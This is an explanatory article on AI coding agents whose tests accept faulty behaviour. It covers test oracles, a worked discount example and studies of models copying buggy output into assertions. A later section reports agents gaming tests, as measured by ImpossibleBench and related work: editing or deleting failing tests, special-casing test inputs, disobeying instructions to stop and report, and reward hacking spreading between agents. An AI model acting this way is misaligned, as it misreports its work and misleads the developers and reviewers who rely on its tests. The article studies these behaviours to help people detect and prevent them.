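# Tests by AI coding agents that accept known failures as correct behaviour

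## What a test checks, and how it can pass on broken code

An AI coding agent is a language model that edits the files of a software project, runs commands and tests, reads the results, and repeats these steps until it marks the task as done. Agents write tests as well as programs, and some of those tests pass even though the program is broken. Such a test may assert that the faulty result is correct, accept both success and failure, or never reach the step that fails. People who rely on the test then believe that a broken feature works.

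A software test is a short piece of code that runs part of a program and checks the output. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026) splits a test into four parts: an input, the program under test, the output, and the test oracle, which is whatever decides whether the output is correct. The paper's running example is a function that returns true for leap years. It is easy to run the function on the year 1900 and read the answer, but judging the answer takes knowledge from outside the program, namely that a year divisible by 100 is a leap year only if it is also divisible by 400. For most real programs, nobody has written down such a rule, and working out the right answer by hand takes a lot of effort.

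In most tests the oracle consists of assertions, statements that compare what the program did with what the author accepts. In Python, `assert result == 90` is an assertion. If the comparison is false, the statement raises an error, and the test runner (the tool that executes the tests) reports a failure. *SWT-Bench* (Mündler et al., 2024), a benchmark for agents that write tests, applies the usual rule that a test fails if running it throws any error, whether or not the error comes from an assertion, and passes otherwise. So a test with no assertions, or whose assertions never run, passes as long as nothing crashes.

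A project's tests together form its test suite. Developers propose a change as a pull request, a set of edits that others review before merging it into the project. Continuous integration (CI) automatically runs the suite on each proposed change and shows the result as pass or fail, by convention green or red. Banik, Chowdhury and Shamim (2026), in *All Smoke, No Alarm*, describe agents that start from an issue or a prompt, plan the work, write the code and the tests, open the pull request and in some cases revise it after reviewers comment. They cite counts of more than 932,000 pull requests by agents in more than 116,000 repositories. *Validation Evidence in LLM Repair Agents* (2026) points out that during a repair the agent also decides what to test, when and how, without being instructed to produce a test that fails on the faulty code. A reviewer who opens the pull request sees test files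 and a green mark from CI, but both can be present even if the tests check nothing.

### The outcomes a test accepts

The term "test oracle" goes back to William Howden in 1978. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, a survey by Barr, Harman and colleagues, defines a test oracle as a predicate that takes what the tester did to the program and what the tester observed, and returns true if the behaviour is acceptable and false if it is not. For a fixed input, then, the set of outcomes on which a test passes, which we will call A, completely describes the test.

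The test `assert result == 90` passes only if the result is 90. `assert result is not None` passes for any result except `None`, Python's representation of a missing value (null in other languages), so 90, 110, -4 and a piece of text would all pass. `assert True` passes whatever the result is, and *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (Harman, O'Hearn and Sengupta, 2025) gives it as an example of a test without value.

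Barr and colleagues count anything a tester can observe as an outcome, including the contents of a database and the time a run takes. On a web page, the outcome might be a confirmation message, or an error message in the same place.

A test masks a defect if the outcome that the defect produces lies in A. It also masks the defect if the check never runs, as here:

```python
if result < 100:
    assert result == 90
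```

If the program wrongly returns 110, the condition is false, so Python skips the assertion and the test passes. We can treat this as an example of the first case, because the guard has enlarged A to include every value from 100 upwards as well as 90. Annotations that make the runner skip a whole test have a similar effect, although the runner at least lists that test as skipped.

Tests often accept more values than their writers intended. Harman and colleagues give the example of a product database in which a new product should start with an empty list of supplier locations. The test asserts `not locs`, which reads like "there are no locations". In Python, however, `not locs` is true both for an empty list and for `None`, so the test still passes if the code that creates products fails to create the list. Their stricter version requires that the value is not `None` and that its length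 is zero.

### One faulty discount, four tests

Take a shop that gives a 10% discount. On a price of 100 the customer should pay 90. The programmer has typed a plus where a minus belongs:

```python
def discounted(price, percent):
    return price + price * percent / 100
```

For a price of 100 and a discount of 10%, the function returns 110. Correcting the sign makes it return 90. The table shows the results of running four tests on both versions with this input. Whoever wrote the last test confused the discount with the discounted price.

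| Test | Outcomes it accepts | Faulty code (returns 110) | Corrected code (returns 90) | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| equals 90 | 90 | fails | passes | fault-revealing |
| equals 110 | 110 | passes | fails | fault-enforcing |
| is not null | anything but null | passes | passes | weak |
| equals 10 | 10 | fails | fails | invalid |

The class names come from *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis, 2026), which also measures how often a language model produces each class. The classes are defined only by a test's results on the faulty code and the corrected code. A fault-revealing test fails on the faulty code and passes on the corrected code, a fault-enforcing test passes on the faulty code and fails on the corrected code, a weak test passes on both, and an invalid test fails on both. Benchmarks such as SWT-Bench record these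 pairs of results as fail-to-pass, pass-to-fail, pass-to-pass and fail-to-fail, respectively. Because the invalid test would also fail on a correct discount, its failure on the faulty one is not evidence of the sign error.

Whether a test in the table reveals a fault depends on the fault. If the programmer had instead forgotten the `return` statement, the Python function would return `None`, and "is not null" would be a fault-revealing test. "Equals 90", the best test in the table, would miss a function that always takes off 10, whatever the percentage, because it also turns 100 into 90. Revealing that fault takes a second input, such as 200, where the right answer is 180 and the faulty function gives 190. *Validation Evidence in LLM Repair Agents* likewise notes that valid fail-to-pass tests can cover a single manifestation of a problem and so steer the repair towards a partial fix.

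Banik and colleagues use "weak" in another sense. They classify tests by how the assertions are worded, without running them on faulty code, and count a check that a value exists as weak. This is a fair rule of thumb, because most wrong answers would also pass such a check. But it is based only on wording, so "equals 110" would count as strong even if 110 were the wrong answer.

### What happens when someone repairs the code

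The right-hand results in the table are available only after somebody has corrected the function. When the test is added to the suite, only the faulty version exists, and both "equals 110" and "is not null" pass on it. Any sound test of a working function also passes, so the CI report looks the same in each case. Charoosaei and colleagues therefore hold that one can recognise a fault-enforcing test only relative to a corrected version of the code. A reviewer can still reject "equals 110" by working out the discount by hand, which gives the correct result without the corrected code.

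Now a customer complains, and a developer changes the plus to a minus. The program is now correct, but the "equals 110" test fails, which normally means a change has broken something. Harman and colleagues sort the possible histories of a test over two successive revisions of a program into eight categories. They describe this one as a test that "wrongly flagged a fix as a new failure" and consider it the most misleading of the eight. The developer has to find out whether the fix broke something or the test was wrong all along, which can mean going through recent changes to the program and the tests, according to Charoosaei and colleagues.

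The "is not null" test passed while customers were paying 110 and still passes after the repair, so nothing draws attention to it. If another change brings the plus sign back a year later, the test will pass again. Harman and colleagues also warn that a test that misses a bug now will miss the same bug in later revisions, and that in the meantime developers will think their code is better than it is. A fault-enforcing test at least fails when someone repairs the fault, which exposes the test, but someone has to discover the fault by other means first.

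Cem Kaner, in *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing*, distinguishes a miss, where one believes the program passed although it did something wrong, from a false alarm, where one believes it failed although it behaved properly. Barr and colleagues define the related properties formally. Let G be the set of correct outcomes, here just 90, and A the set of outcomes the oracle accepts. The oracle is sound if everything it accepts is correct (A lies inside G), and complete if it accepts everything correct (G lies inside A). An unsound oracle allows misses, and an incomplete one allows false alarms. "Equals 90" is sound and complete for this input. "Is not null" is complete but unsound, so it can miss but never raises a false alarm on this input. "Equals 110" is neither, so it produces a miss before the repair and a false alarm after it.

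False alarms can also come from a set that is merely too small. *Multi-SWT-Bench* (2026) reports a case from Catch2, a testing framework for the language C++. An agent had written four tests for a real bug, and all four failed before the official fix and passed after it. The suite nevertheless went red, because an existing test compared the framework's entire printed output with a saved copy. Adding the new tests had changed the output, with the summary line moving from 409 test cases to 411, and the saved copy was the only outcome that the old test accepted. Nothing was wrong with the program. Developers who have met a few failures like this learn that the right response to a red test is sometimes to edit the test, and they are not mistaken. (The same summary line also lists 7 tests as skipped and 11 as "failed as expected", two results that normally leave a suite green.)

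### Characterization tests

Developers have a respectable practice that produces tests very like "equals 110". They often have to restructure old code that has no tests and whose purpose nobody fully remembers. Before changing it, they write characterization tests, which record what the code currently does, so that any accidental change makes a test fail. Michael Feathers, the programmer who coined the term, justifies the practice in his book *Working Effectively with Legacy Code* by arguing that in nearly every old system, what it does matters more than what it is supposed to do. The blog post *quote characterization tests* (2016) reproduces the passage.

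Feathers's article *Characterization Testing* demonstrates the method on a small function that seems to strip HTML tags from text. He writes a test named `x`, because he does not yet know what the function does, and uses null as a placeholder for the expected value. The test fails, and the error message contains the real output, "plain text". He pastes that output into the assertion, reruns the test to see it pass, and renames it `doesNotChangeUntaggedText`. He admits that this feels like cheating, since nobody has thought about what the answer should be.

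Next he finds that the function turns the input `<>` into an empty string. He says that whether this is a bug depends on the context, and that he would often leave the test in place until someone establishes that it is one. He recalls fixing a bug early in his career and getting complaints from users who had come to depend on the old behaviour. He argues that once a system is in use, developers need to know when they are changing its behaviour, whether or not they think that behaviour is right.

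Mark Seemann (2025), in *empirical characterization testing*, stresses that recording a behaviour does not make it correct or desirable. He is also a little uneasy about editing the test until it passes, since a careless edit could leave an assertion that can never fail. He instead writes the assertion he expects to hold, sees it pass, then sabotages the program and checks that the test fails on the expected line. His test of a method that updates a restaurant booking and sends an email had three assertions, and he sabotaged the code in three different ways. This procedure guards against assertions that accept everything, but not against wrong expected values. The assertion "equals 110" would pass it easily, because almost any sabotage of the faulty discount changes the 110.

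Going by results alone, a characterization test that happens to capture a bug is a fault-enforcing test. It passes on the faulty code and fails on the corrected code like any other. The difference lies in what its author knew and told the next reader. Before restructuring the shop's pricing code, a careful developer might write:

```python
def test_discount_current_behaviour():
    # Recorded before restructuring the pricing code.
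    # The price goes UP. Probably a bug; not yet confirmed.
    assert discounted(100, 10) == 110
```

When someone later corrects the sign, this test will fail. The developer can quickly see why from the comment and change the expected value to 90 in the same pull request. Until then, anyone who reads the tests can see that the discount is suspect.

If an agent runs the function, reads 110 in the output and writes the same assertion under the name `test_ten_percent_discount`, with no comment, it has followed Feathers's steps but presented the result as a requirement. Mughal and Bilal observe that one assertion can be based on a written specification and another with the same syntax on a model's guess. A colleague who finds `== 110` under that name cannot tell from the line whether the number came from the shop's price rules or from the faulty function.

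## How faulty output becomes the expected result

Suppose a developer asks an agent to test the discount function with the wrong sign, and nothing else in the project explains the discount. A typical run goes like this:

1. The agent opens the file and reads `price + price * percent / 100`.
2. It picks an input, say a price of 100 and a discount of 10%, and needs an expected value. It can work the value out from the formula, or run the function and copy the output. Either way it gets 110.
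3. It writes `assert discounted(100, 10) == 110`.
4. It runs the test, which passes.
5. If a test fails, it reads the error message, edits the test and goes back to step 4.

The defect enters at step 2, when the program's answer becomes the expected answer. Later steps in the loop don't remove it, because steps 4 and 5 compare the test only with the function that produced that answer.

The agent does have some independent information. The function is named `discounted`, and language models have been trained on a lot of text about discounts, so the model may well write 90 at step 2. The test then fails with a message like "expected 90, got 110", which doesn't show which number is wrong. If the task is to deliver a passing test file, the quickest edit is to replace the 90 with 110. Charoosaei and colleagues identify two causes. A model may take the code's behaviour for the intended behaviour,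 and the surrounding tool may accept a test only if it passes on the present code.

*Design choices made by LLM-based test generators prevent them from finding bugs* (Mathews and Nagappan, 2024) gives a small example of the first cause. A function called `find_sum` returns `a + b + 1` instead of `a + b`. GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, wrote five assertions for it, including that the sum of 1 and 2 is 4 and that the sum of 0 and 0 is 1. The expected value in all five is one too high. Copilot did not run its tests at the time, so the wrong values must have come from the model's reading of the code.

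### Keeping only the tests that pass

Many test generators explicitly require tests to pass on the current code. CoverAgent, an open-source tool from the company CodiumAI, aims to raise coverage, the share of a program's lines that the tests execute. It asks a model for several tests and keeps only those that compile, run, pass on the current code, and raise coverage. It then repeats this with a prompt that discourages tests similar to the ones that failed. CoverUp, a research tool, asks for tests of each uncovered piece of code and, when a test fails, sends the failure back to the model for repair.

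The rule discards two of the four classes of test, fault-revealing and invalid, because both fail on the faulty code. It keeps only fault-enforcing and weak tests, however good the model is.

The rule makes sense if the present code is correct, but the tool doesn't establish whether it is. These tools produce regression tests, which are meant to detect later changes in behaviour, and any such test that fails on correct code is a mistake. Models also write many broken tests.

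Mathews and Nagappan studied the problem using 287 faulty programs that students had written for an introductory Python course in Singapore. They generated tests for each program with three tools, using GPT-4o for CoverAgent and CoverUp, and ran the tests on both the student's program and a reference solution. They also modified the tools' workflow to recover the tests that CoverAgent and CoverUp had discarded.

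| Tool | Fails on faulty, passes on reference | Fails on both | Passes on both | Passes on faulty, fails on reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot | 194 | 66 | 15 | 12 |
| CoverAgent | 470 (discarded) | 1,296 (discarded) | 116 | 171 |
| CoverUp | 400 (discarded) | 235 (discarded) | 29 | 62 |

The discarded entries count individual tests, while the others count test suites, one per program. CoverAgent delivered a suite for all 287 programs, and 171 (59.6%) passed on the faulty program and failed on the correct one. CoverUp delivered only 91 suites, and 62 (68.1%) did the same. One fault-enforcing test is enough to put a suite in the last column, so the share of individual tests that enforce a fault must be lower. Copilot differs from the other two in its prompts and workflow as well as the filter, so comparing it with them doesn't isolate the filter's effect.

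About 27% of the tests that CoverAgent rejected for failing would have revealed the fault, as would 63% of those that CoverUp rejected. These shares are high partly because the researchers chose only faulty programs; on correct programs they would be zero. But someone using such a tool on new code doesn't know whether the code is faulty, and the tool deletes the failing tests that would help them find out.

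A filter can also leave a bug untested rather than keep a test that asserts the wrong result. From January 2016 to May 2019, SymPy, a Python library for symbolic mathematics, omitted the opening dot from its Morse code for the digit 1. When Mathews and Nagappan gave this code to CoverAgent and CoverUp, both discarded the tests that encoded a 1. The finished suite would contain no false assertion about the digit, but a reader could easily overlook that it contained no test of the digit at all.

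A developer whose new test fails normally checks whether the code or the test is wrong. Charoosaei and colleagues suggest that test generators should do the same and report a failing test as a possible fault. In their experiment, they kept tests that still failed after six rounds of revision, which existing tools would have dropped, and some of those tests revealed the fault.

### Judging an assertion beside faulty code

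Removing the filter would not help much if the model writes 110 at step 2 anyway. In *Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?*, Konstantinou, Degiovanni and Papadakis (2024) studied this by showing a model a Java method, a test without its final assertion, and a proposed assertion, then asking for a one-word verdict on whether the assertion was correct. The examples came from 24 open-source projects, with up to 1,000 for each condition. They created the faulty code with a tool that makes small changes to a method.

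The important comparison uses the same correct assertion twice and changes only the code next to it. A model that evaluated the assertion against the intended behaviour would give the same answer both times. The table shows how often each model recognised the correct assertion when the prompt included the whole class and its documentation. The results for GPT-5-mini, a reasoning model, come from a replication in a later version of the paper.

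| Model | Beside correct code | Beside faulty code |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 44.3% | 37.2% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 55.2% | 39.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60.3% | 46.6% |
| Codestral | 80.6% | 72.0% |
| GPT-5-mini | 92.5% | 65.4% |

Every model did worse when shown the faulty code. When asked why it had rejected a correct assertion, one model answered that the method "is expected to return -2", a value it had taken from the implementation. Warning GPT-4o-mini that the code might be buggy changed its overall accuracy slightly, but it still based its verdicts on the code.

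GPT-5-mini was the most accurate model when shown correct code, but its accuracy also fell the most with incorrect code, by 27 points. *Measuring the Influence of Incorrect Code on Test Generation* (2024) reports something similar for tests that models write themselves. The accuracy of GPT-4 Turbo's tests was 51.5% with correct code in the prompt and 27.3% with incorrect code. Llama 3's accuracy was so low in both conditions (5.9% and 10.0%) that it had little room to fall. Perhaps models that read code better also follow faulty code more closely. Two comparisons can't establish that, but they suggest that greater capability alone won't remove the problem.

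The verdict task has weaknesses. Three of the four original models recognised a correct assertion only about half the time, even beside correct code. When asked for reasons, they often said an assertion was true but too vague, so a rejection doesn't always mean the model expected another value. The models were better at rejecting wrong assertions beside faulty code (77% to 96% of the time with the fullest prompt). But the researchers took those assertions from failed attempts to test the correct program, so most probably did not state the faulty program's output. Whether a model would approve "equals 110" beside the faulty discount is a separate question, which requires having models write the tests.

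### Tests written after faulty code

In the follow-up, *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) gave five models short programming tasks from three public benchmarks and collected solutions that returned wrong results. They dropped any solution that failed more than half of the benchmark's own tests, so the remaining faults were not trivial to find. The models were GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

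In one arm, the conversation contained the task and the faulty solution, and the user then asked for unit tests, much as someone working with a coding assistant would. In the other, a fresh conversation contained only the task description. The revision loop repaired only compilation errors, so tests that failed on the faulty program stayed in the suite. This means that any difference between the arms can't come from discarding failing tests.

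Tests written from the description alone detected 25% of the faults, compared with about 14% for tests written after the faulty code. A test counted as detecting a fault if it failed on the faulty program and passed on the reference solution. All five models showed this gap, which ranged from 8 percentage points for Llama 3.3 to 18 for GPT-4.1-mini.

In a separate comparison, also with fresh conversations, the researchers found little sign that models given both the description and the code noticed when the two disagreed. Adding the description to the code improved fault detection by only 1.9 points on average, and the description alone did 13.2 points better than the two together. Asking the model to reason first, or to question its own draft afterwards, did not close the gap. When asked to question its draft, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote 7,789 tests, compared with 4,374 from the description alone,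 but still found fewer faults.

Konstantinou and colleagues also recorded how often a test triggered a fault, meaning that it used an input on which the faulty and correct programs give different outputs. Tests written from the description alone often triggered the fewest faults but detected the most. The other tests triggered more faults but missed more of them, which suggests that their expected values were wrong. This is an inference, because the researchers did not grade the expected values directly, but neither the number of tests nor the coverage explains the difference.

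The benchmarks use small, self-contained functions with written descriptions, which much real code lacks. The description need not be very good, though. On one benchmark, tests written from deliberately vague or incomplete descriptions still detected 11 to 14 points more faults than tests written from the original description together with the code.

*Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (Zhao, Zhou and Cohen, 2026) examined larger programs, testing 11 models on 318 methods with real bugs from open-source Java projects. One method, `StringUtils.equals`, should return true when it compares the string "abc" with a `StringBuilder` containing the same text. The buggy version calls a built-in comparison that returns false whenever the types differ. A model given this version wrote a test that passes only if the method returns false.

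Zhao and colleagues compared the tests that models wrote from the buggy version of each method with those they wrote from the fixed version. The buggy version led to significantly more fault-enforcing tests and fewer fault-revealing ones, and it also made tools that revise tests over several rounds perform worse. In their remedy, the model first describes in writing what the method is supposed to do, then writes tests from that description with the code removed from the prompt. In the `StringUtils.equals` example, the new test expected true and exposed the bug.

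A description derived from buggy code can help because a sentence such as "compares the contents of two pieces of text" leaves out the faulty line, and the model can fill in the usual meaning. Zhao and colleagues found that the description had to replace the code; adding it beside the code did not meaningfully reduce the effect. This agrees with the follow-up by Konstantinou and colleagues, where summarising the code first still left detection 15.5 points below that of tests written from the task description alone. Some descriptions inherit the bug, and tests written from them will too.

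The tendency to write tests that agree with the code can be useful once somebody has reported a bug. AssertFlip, a tool described in the University of Waterloo's *New AI tool can automate bug reproduction tests*, asks a model for a test that passes on the buggy program, then inverts it so that it fails because of the bug. Unlike the loop above, AssertFlip starts from a report that the behaviour is wrong.

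### Expected values from requirements

If code is a poor source of expected values, they can come instead from a statement of what the program should do. Ma and Eisty (2026), in *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions*, tried this with ten real bugs from Apache Commons Lang, a Java library. For each bug, they wrote a requirement in plain language and gave it to five models with the method's name and signature but no source code. Each model had to write Java code that computes the right answer, so that the code can serve as an oracle for many inputs.

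The researchers compared the models' answers with an oracle they had written from the requirement and with the actual implementation. DeepSeek-V3, the best model, agreed with the oracle in 88.9% of cases and with the implementation in 85.9%. Llama 3, Qwen3 and Mistral-7B also agreed more often with the oracle, by 2 to 3 percentage points, while Gemma-3n agreed very slightly more often with the implementation.

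The requirement and the code agreed in 95.8% of cases, so the gap of 3 points could not have been much more than 4. Where they differed, DeepSeek-V3's output usually matched the requirement. This is a good result for a model that hasn't seen the code, but it is based on very few such cases.

Accuracy varied from bug to bug. All five models were perfect on a time-zone lookup, and all did badly on a rule that chooses a number type by counting digits. Giving a model the requirement therefore doesn't guarantee a correct oracle, because the model still has to work out the answer.

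There are stronger reasons not to generalise from this study. Ma and Eisty derived each requirement by hand from the difference between the buggy and the fixed code, so it described the very behaviour that the bug violated. A real requirement, written before anyone knows of the bug, may never mention that behaviour. All ten bugs come from one library of text and number utilities in the Defects4J benchmark. Molinelli, Di Grazia, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Generate Useful Test Oracles?*, warn that models have probably seen such benchmarks in training, in which case a model might recall the correct method without having read it in the prompt. Zhao and colleagues use the same benchmark, so this concern applies to their remedy too. The five models in Ma and Eisty's study are also older or smaller than the ones behind the leading coding agents of 2026, which could make the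 results too pessimistic.

The study also didn't test the same models with the code visible, so it can't show how much hiding the code helped. The comparison of 25% with 14% is better evidence for that. Ma and Eisty call their work a pilot. It provides evidence that the approach can work on well-specified functions, but it doesn't estimate how often the approach will work.

Even under favourable conditions, model-written tests currently seem to catch few faults. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) gave models inputs already known to trigger a fault and explicit descriptions of the intended behaviour, but the resulting test suites caught at most about 30% of the faults. Providing requirements makes a model less likely to write a test that enforces a fault, but someone still has to check the expected values.

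### A recorder that names its tests

Test generators recorded programs' current behaviour long before language models. EvoSuite, a Java tool from 2011, searches for inputs that exercise as much of the code as possible, runs the program on them and turns the observed results into assertions. Randoop does much the same with random inputs. Both treat the current program as correct, so for the faulty discount they would record 110 as the expected result. As Molinelli and colleagues note, such assertions miss failures that depend on what the program is supposed to do.

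A language model can do better than a tool that only records the code's current output, because it can expect 90 when the code returns 110. In the student programs, 194 of Copilot's 287 test suites failed on the faulty version and passed on the reference, which a recording tool could achieve only by accident. The pass-only rule removes this advantage, so the model becomes a more expensive recording tool, and not a much stronger one. When Konstantinou and colleagues in 2024 kept only the model's assertions that passed on correct code, the resulting tests detected 18% to 21% of small deliberate changes to the code, compared with 17% to 20% for EvoSuite's assertions on the same tests.

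What is new is the presentation. An EvoSuite test has a name like `test0` and variables with numbers for names, and it is hard to read. Its documentation and the research on it treat the assertions as records that a person must check before using them to find faults. A language model might write this for the same function:

```python
def test_loyal_customers_pay_the_discounted_price():
    """A 10% discount is applied to the full price."""
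    assert discounted(100, 10) == 110
```

EvoSuite would have recorded the same assertion. But the test's name and comment describe a reasonable rule for the shop, so a reviewer who reads the first two lines and sees the test pass has little reason to do the subtraction themselves. The name and comment may also make whoever later corrects the sign doubt the correction.

A test's wording may also influence the next model that works on the code. Konstantinou and colleagues replaced the descriptive test and variable names in developer-written tests with names like `test0` and `var0`. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy in judging the assertions fell from 62.5% to 47.1% with the fullest prompt, and the other three models lost between 2 and 10 points. Models evidently use names as clues to what the program should do, which helps when the names are right, as they were in that experiment. If a wrong expected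 value has a convincing name, a later agent that reads both files will find that the code and the test agree on 110, although the number in the test came from the code.

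## Why agents change a failing test instead of the code

An agent can also overwrite a correct expected value in an existing test. Suppose `assert discounted(100, 10) == 90` fails while an agent is working on the shop's pricing code. The agent can correct the sign in the function, replace the 90 with 110, or stop and tell the developer that the test and the code conflict. Replacing the number makes the suite pass, as fixing the function would, but the test then requires the faulty result it used to catch. Deleting the test would also make the suite pass.

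Developers have reported agents changing or deleting failing tests. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) cites a Reddit user who complained that Claude, faced with failing unit tests, "just casually deleted my test file". The complaint shows that the behaviour occurs, but not how often or what triggered it. Some tools are designed specifically to edit tests, such as the healer agent in Playwright, a framework for browser tests. However, *Testing with Coding Agents* (Milanese, Salzano and colleagues, 2026) found that pull requests with agent involvement modify and delete existing tests less often than human-written ones.

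An agent could change a failing test instead of the code because it was asked to make the tests pass, has permission to write to the test files, receives repeated reports of failure, or was rewarded in training for passing tests. Researchers have measured the effects of wording, file access and feedback in experiments, but the role of training in any particular edit is an inference.

### Tasks that no honest solution can pass

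In an ordinary project, it is hard to tell whether a test edit was legitimate without first establishing what the program should do. Zhong and colleagues avoided this problem by deliberately having Claude Sonnet 4 alter tests so that they contradicted the task description. The tasks came from LiveCodeBench, a set of self-contained algorithm problems, and SWE-bench, a set of real issues from open-source Python projects.

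The researchers altered the tests in two ways. A one-off change replaces a single expected value, so if f(2) should be 4, the test now expects 5. A conflicting change keeps the original assertion and adds a second one that contradicts it, so the suite expects f(2) to be both 4 and 5. For SWE-bench, the researchers ran each altered test against the official fix and the unrepaired code, and discarded it if it passed on either. That left 349 tasks of each kind. LiveCodeBench supplied another 103 of each kind, which were not checked this way because LiveCodeBench has no standard solutions.

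The agents could normally read and edit the test files. They were told to follow the task description, not to modify the tests, and to stop and explain if a test contradicted the description. A program that follows the description fails the altered test, so an agent can pass the suite only by changing the test or writing code that departs from the description. Zhong and colleagues call the share of tasks passed the cheating rate, which should ideally be zero.

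GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones. On the conflicting tasks, Claude Opus 4.1 passed 50% and OpenAI's o3 passed 49%. Rates were much lower on LiveCodeBench, where GPT-5 passed 2.9% of the one-off tasks. More capable models generally cheated more, although Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7.

The models also differed in how they passed the conflicting SWE-bench tasks. The Claude models and Qwen3-Coder, an open model from Alibaba, mainly edited the tests (in more than 79% of the cases that passed). OpenAI's models used a wider mix of methods, many of which left the test file alone and changed the program to fit it, for example by recognising the test's input and returning the expected value.

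The altered tests behind these rates really are wrong, so GPT-5's 54% doesn't mean that it would corrupt 54% of sound tests that happened to fail. In one task from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, the altered test required a copied object to have a different class from the original. Claude Sonnet 3.7 reversed the assertion, which made it correct, and added a comment that correctly explained why the classes must be the same. But it had been told not to edit the test file, and should have stopped and reported the problem. Zhong and colleagues did find some cheating on the original SWE-bench and LiveCodeBench tasks, where an honest solution exists. They read a selection of the transcripts that an automatic monitor had flagged there, and most showed real cheating, including edited tests, but a rate can't be calculated from this selection.

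The claim that any pass shows a violation is also stronger for the conflicting tasks than for the one-off ones. No ordinary function can return both 4 and 5 for the same input, regardless of the description. A one-off change contradicts the description only if the description covers the point. In *SpecGuard*, Biyani and Dvijotham (2026) labelled 349 SWE-bench tasks altered in the one-off way and judged that in 51 of them the issue text did not settle whether the altered assertion was correct. One issue was about stacking empty matrices, while the altered assertion expected 8 instead of 6 in a matrix product. An agent that changed the code to produce 8 would get the arithmetic wrong without contradicting the issue text.

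### Wording, file access and repeated failure

Zhong and colleagues then changed the set-up one element at a time. The table shows their results on the conflicting tasks.

| Change | Model | Rate before | Rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict prompt instead of a loose one, LiveCodeBench | GPT-5 | 92% | 1% |
| Strict prompt instead of a loose one, SWE-bench | GPT-5 | 66% | 54% |
| Strict prompt instead of a loose one, SWE-bench | Claude Opus 4.1 | 55% | 50% |
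| One submission instead of several, SWE-bench | average of all models | 38% | 33% |
| Option to stop and call a human, SWE-bench | GPT-5 | 54% | 9% |
| Option to stop and call a human, SWE-bench | o3 | 49% | 12% |

In the experiment where the rate fell from 92% to 1%, the model had no tools and couldn't edit the tests. It received the tests as text and submitted code, so the prompt stopped it from writing code just to pass them. On SWE-bench, where the agents could edit test files, a similar prompt change lowered the rates by only 5 to 12 points.

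The LiveCodeBench results also show more exactly which words in a prompt matter. All the prompts forbade changes to the tests. The loosest included an instruction to implement the function "and pass all tests", and the next one left those words out. GPT-5 and o3 cheated more than 85% of the time with either prompt, so removing the request to pass the tests made little difference. With the strictest prompt, which included instructions to stop if a test was wrong, identify it and explain why it was incorrect, o3 still cheated in 33% of cases.

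Telling an agent how its work will be judged can have a large effect on whether it cheats, though. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave GPT-5.6 Luna, a newer OpenAI model, problems from the LiveCodeBench part of ImpossibleBench. The instructions banned editing the tests and tailoring code to them, and told the agent to write ABORT with an explanation if it couldn't complete the task. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. With an added sentence stating that code passing the visible tests would count as accepted, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 in a group that didn't get the sentence. That comparison group's instructions also described a team, so the sentence wasn't the only difference, but it is the likely cause because agents working alone rarely cheated either. Most projects give an agent similar information, since a pull request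 normally must pass CI before anyone will merge it.

Earlier work in the same project may also influence agents. In Vaid's team experiments, agents could read their teammates' submissions from the previous round. Of those who saw a cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them cheated anyway. Vaid suggests that a code repository could spread the behaviour in the same way. If so, a badly edited test in the history could lead later agents to cheat too. The experiments used small problems and a shared file of submissions, so this remains a conjecture for real repositories.

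Write access matters most for models that usually cheat by editing tests. Zhong and colleagues made the test files effectively read-only by restoring the originals before scoring. This worked particularly well against Claude Opus 4.1, but it did not stop agents from writing code tailored to the tests. Hiding the tests altogether brought cheating close to zero, but agents then solved fewer of the original, solvable tasks because they had lost a useful description of what the code should do. Read-only tests avoided that loss. They suit tasks where the tests should stay the same, but get in the way when a feature changes and its tests must change too.

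Repeated failure increased cheating less than one might expect. Allowing several submissions, with a report of the failed tests after each, raised the average cheating rate from 33% to 38%. It also raised the share of original tasks that the agents solved from 80% to 83%, so removing the feedback means they solve slightly fewer. The easier a SWE-bench task was in its original form, the more often the agents cheated on the impossible version. This counts against the idea that agents change tests mainly because they can't fix the code.

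The option to call a human let an agent end its run by submitting the text `flag_for_human_intervention`. The main instructions had already told agents to stop if they found a contradiction, but an agent that did so still got a failure message and another turn. Adding the option cut GPT-5's rate from 54% to 9%, with a fairly small loss in performance on the original tasks. Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less. A project that wants agents to report conflicts should probably treat a report as a successful end to the task, and check that its own model uses the option.

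### Training on passing tests

Companies train coding models partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, a program scores the attempt, often by running tests, and training makes the actions in high-scoring attempts more likely. An attempt can also pass because the agent weakened a test, which researchers call reward hacking. If the scoring program doesn't detect the change, that attempt gets the same reward as a real repair.

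*ImpossibleBench* measures the behaviour of finished models, so it can't show where the behaviour came from. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), a paper on rewards for coding agents, lists "test-oracle tampering" among the shortcuts an agent may use to satisfy the checker. The category covers changes to assertions, expected outputs and saved snapshots, as well as skipped tests. People who design such rewards therefore have to guard against edited tests.

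Denison and colleagues (2024), cited by Zhong and colleagues, found evidence that training can produce this kind of behaviour. They trained models in simple environments that were easy to game, and the models went on to game more complex ones and sometimes modified their own reward function. These results don't show that a released model changed 90 to 110 because of its rewards. Human developers often update failing tests, and models learn from their code, so an agent might edit a test because that is a common thing to do after a failure.

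Zhong and colleagues found that agents with a fuller set of tools cheated more on SWE-bench than agents with only a command line, which fits the training explanation. They suspect this is because companies mostly train models in set-ups with tools, but they did not test the idea. Someone could test it by training two copies of a model on the same tasks, rewarding test edits for only one copy, and comparing how each responds to a failing test.

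### Catching the change from the agent's transcript

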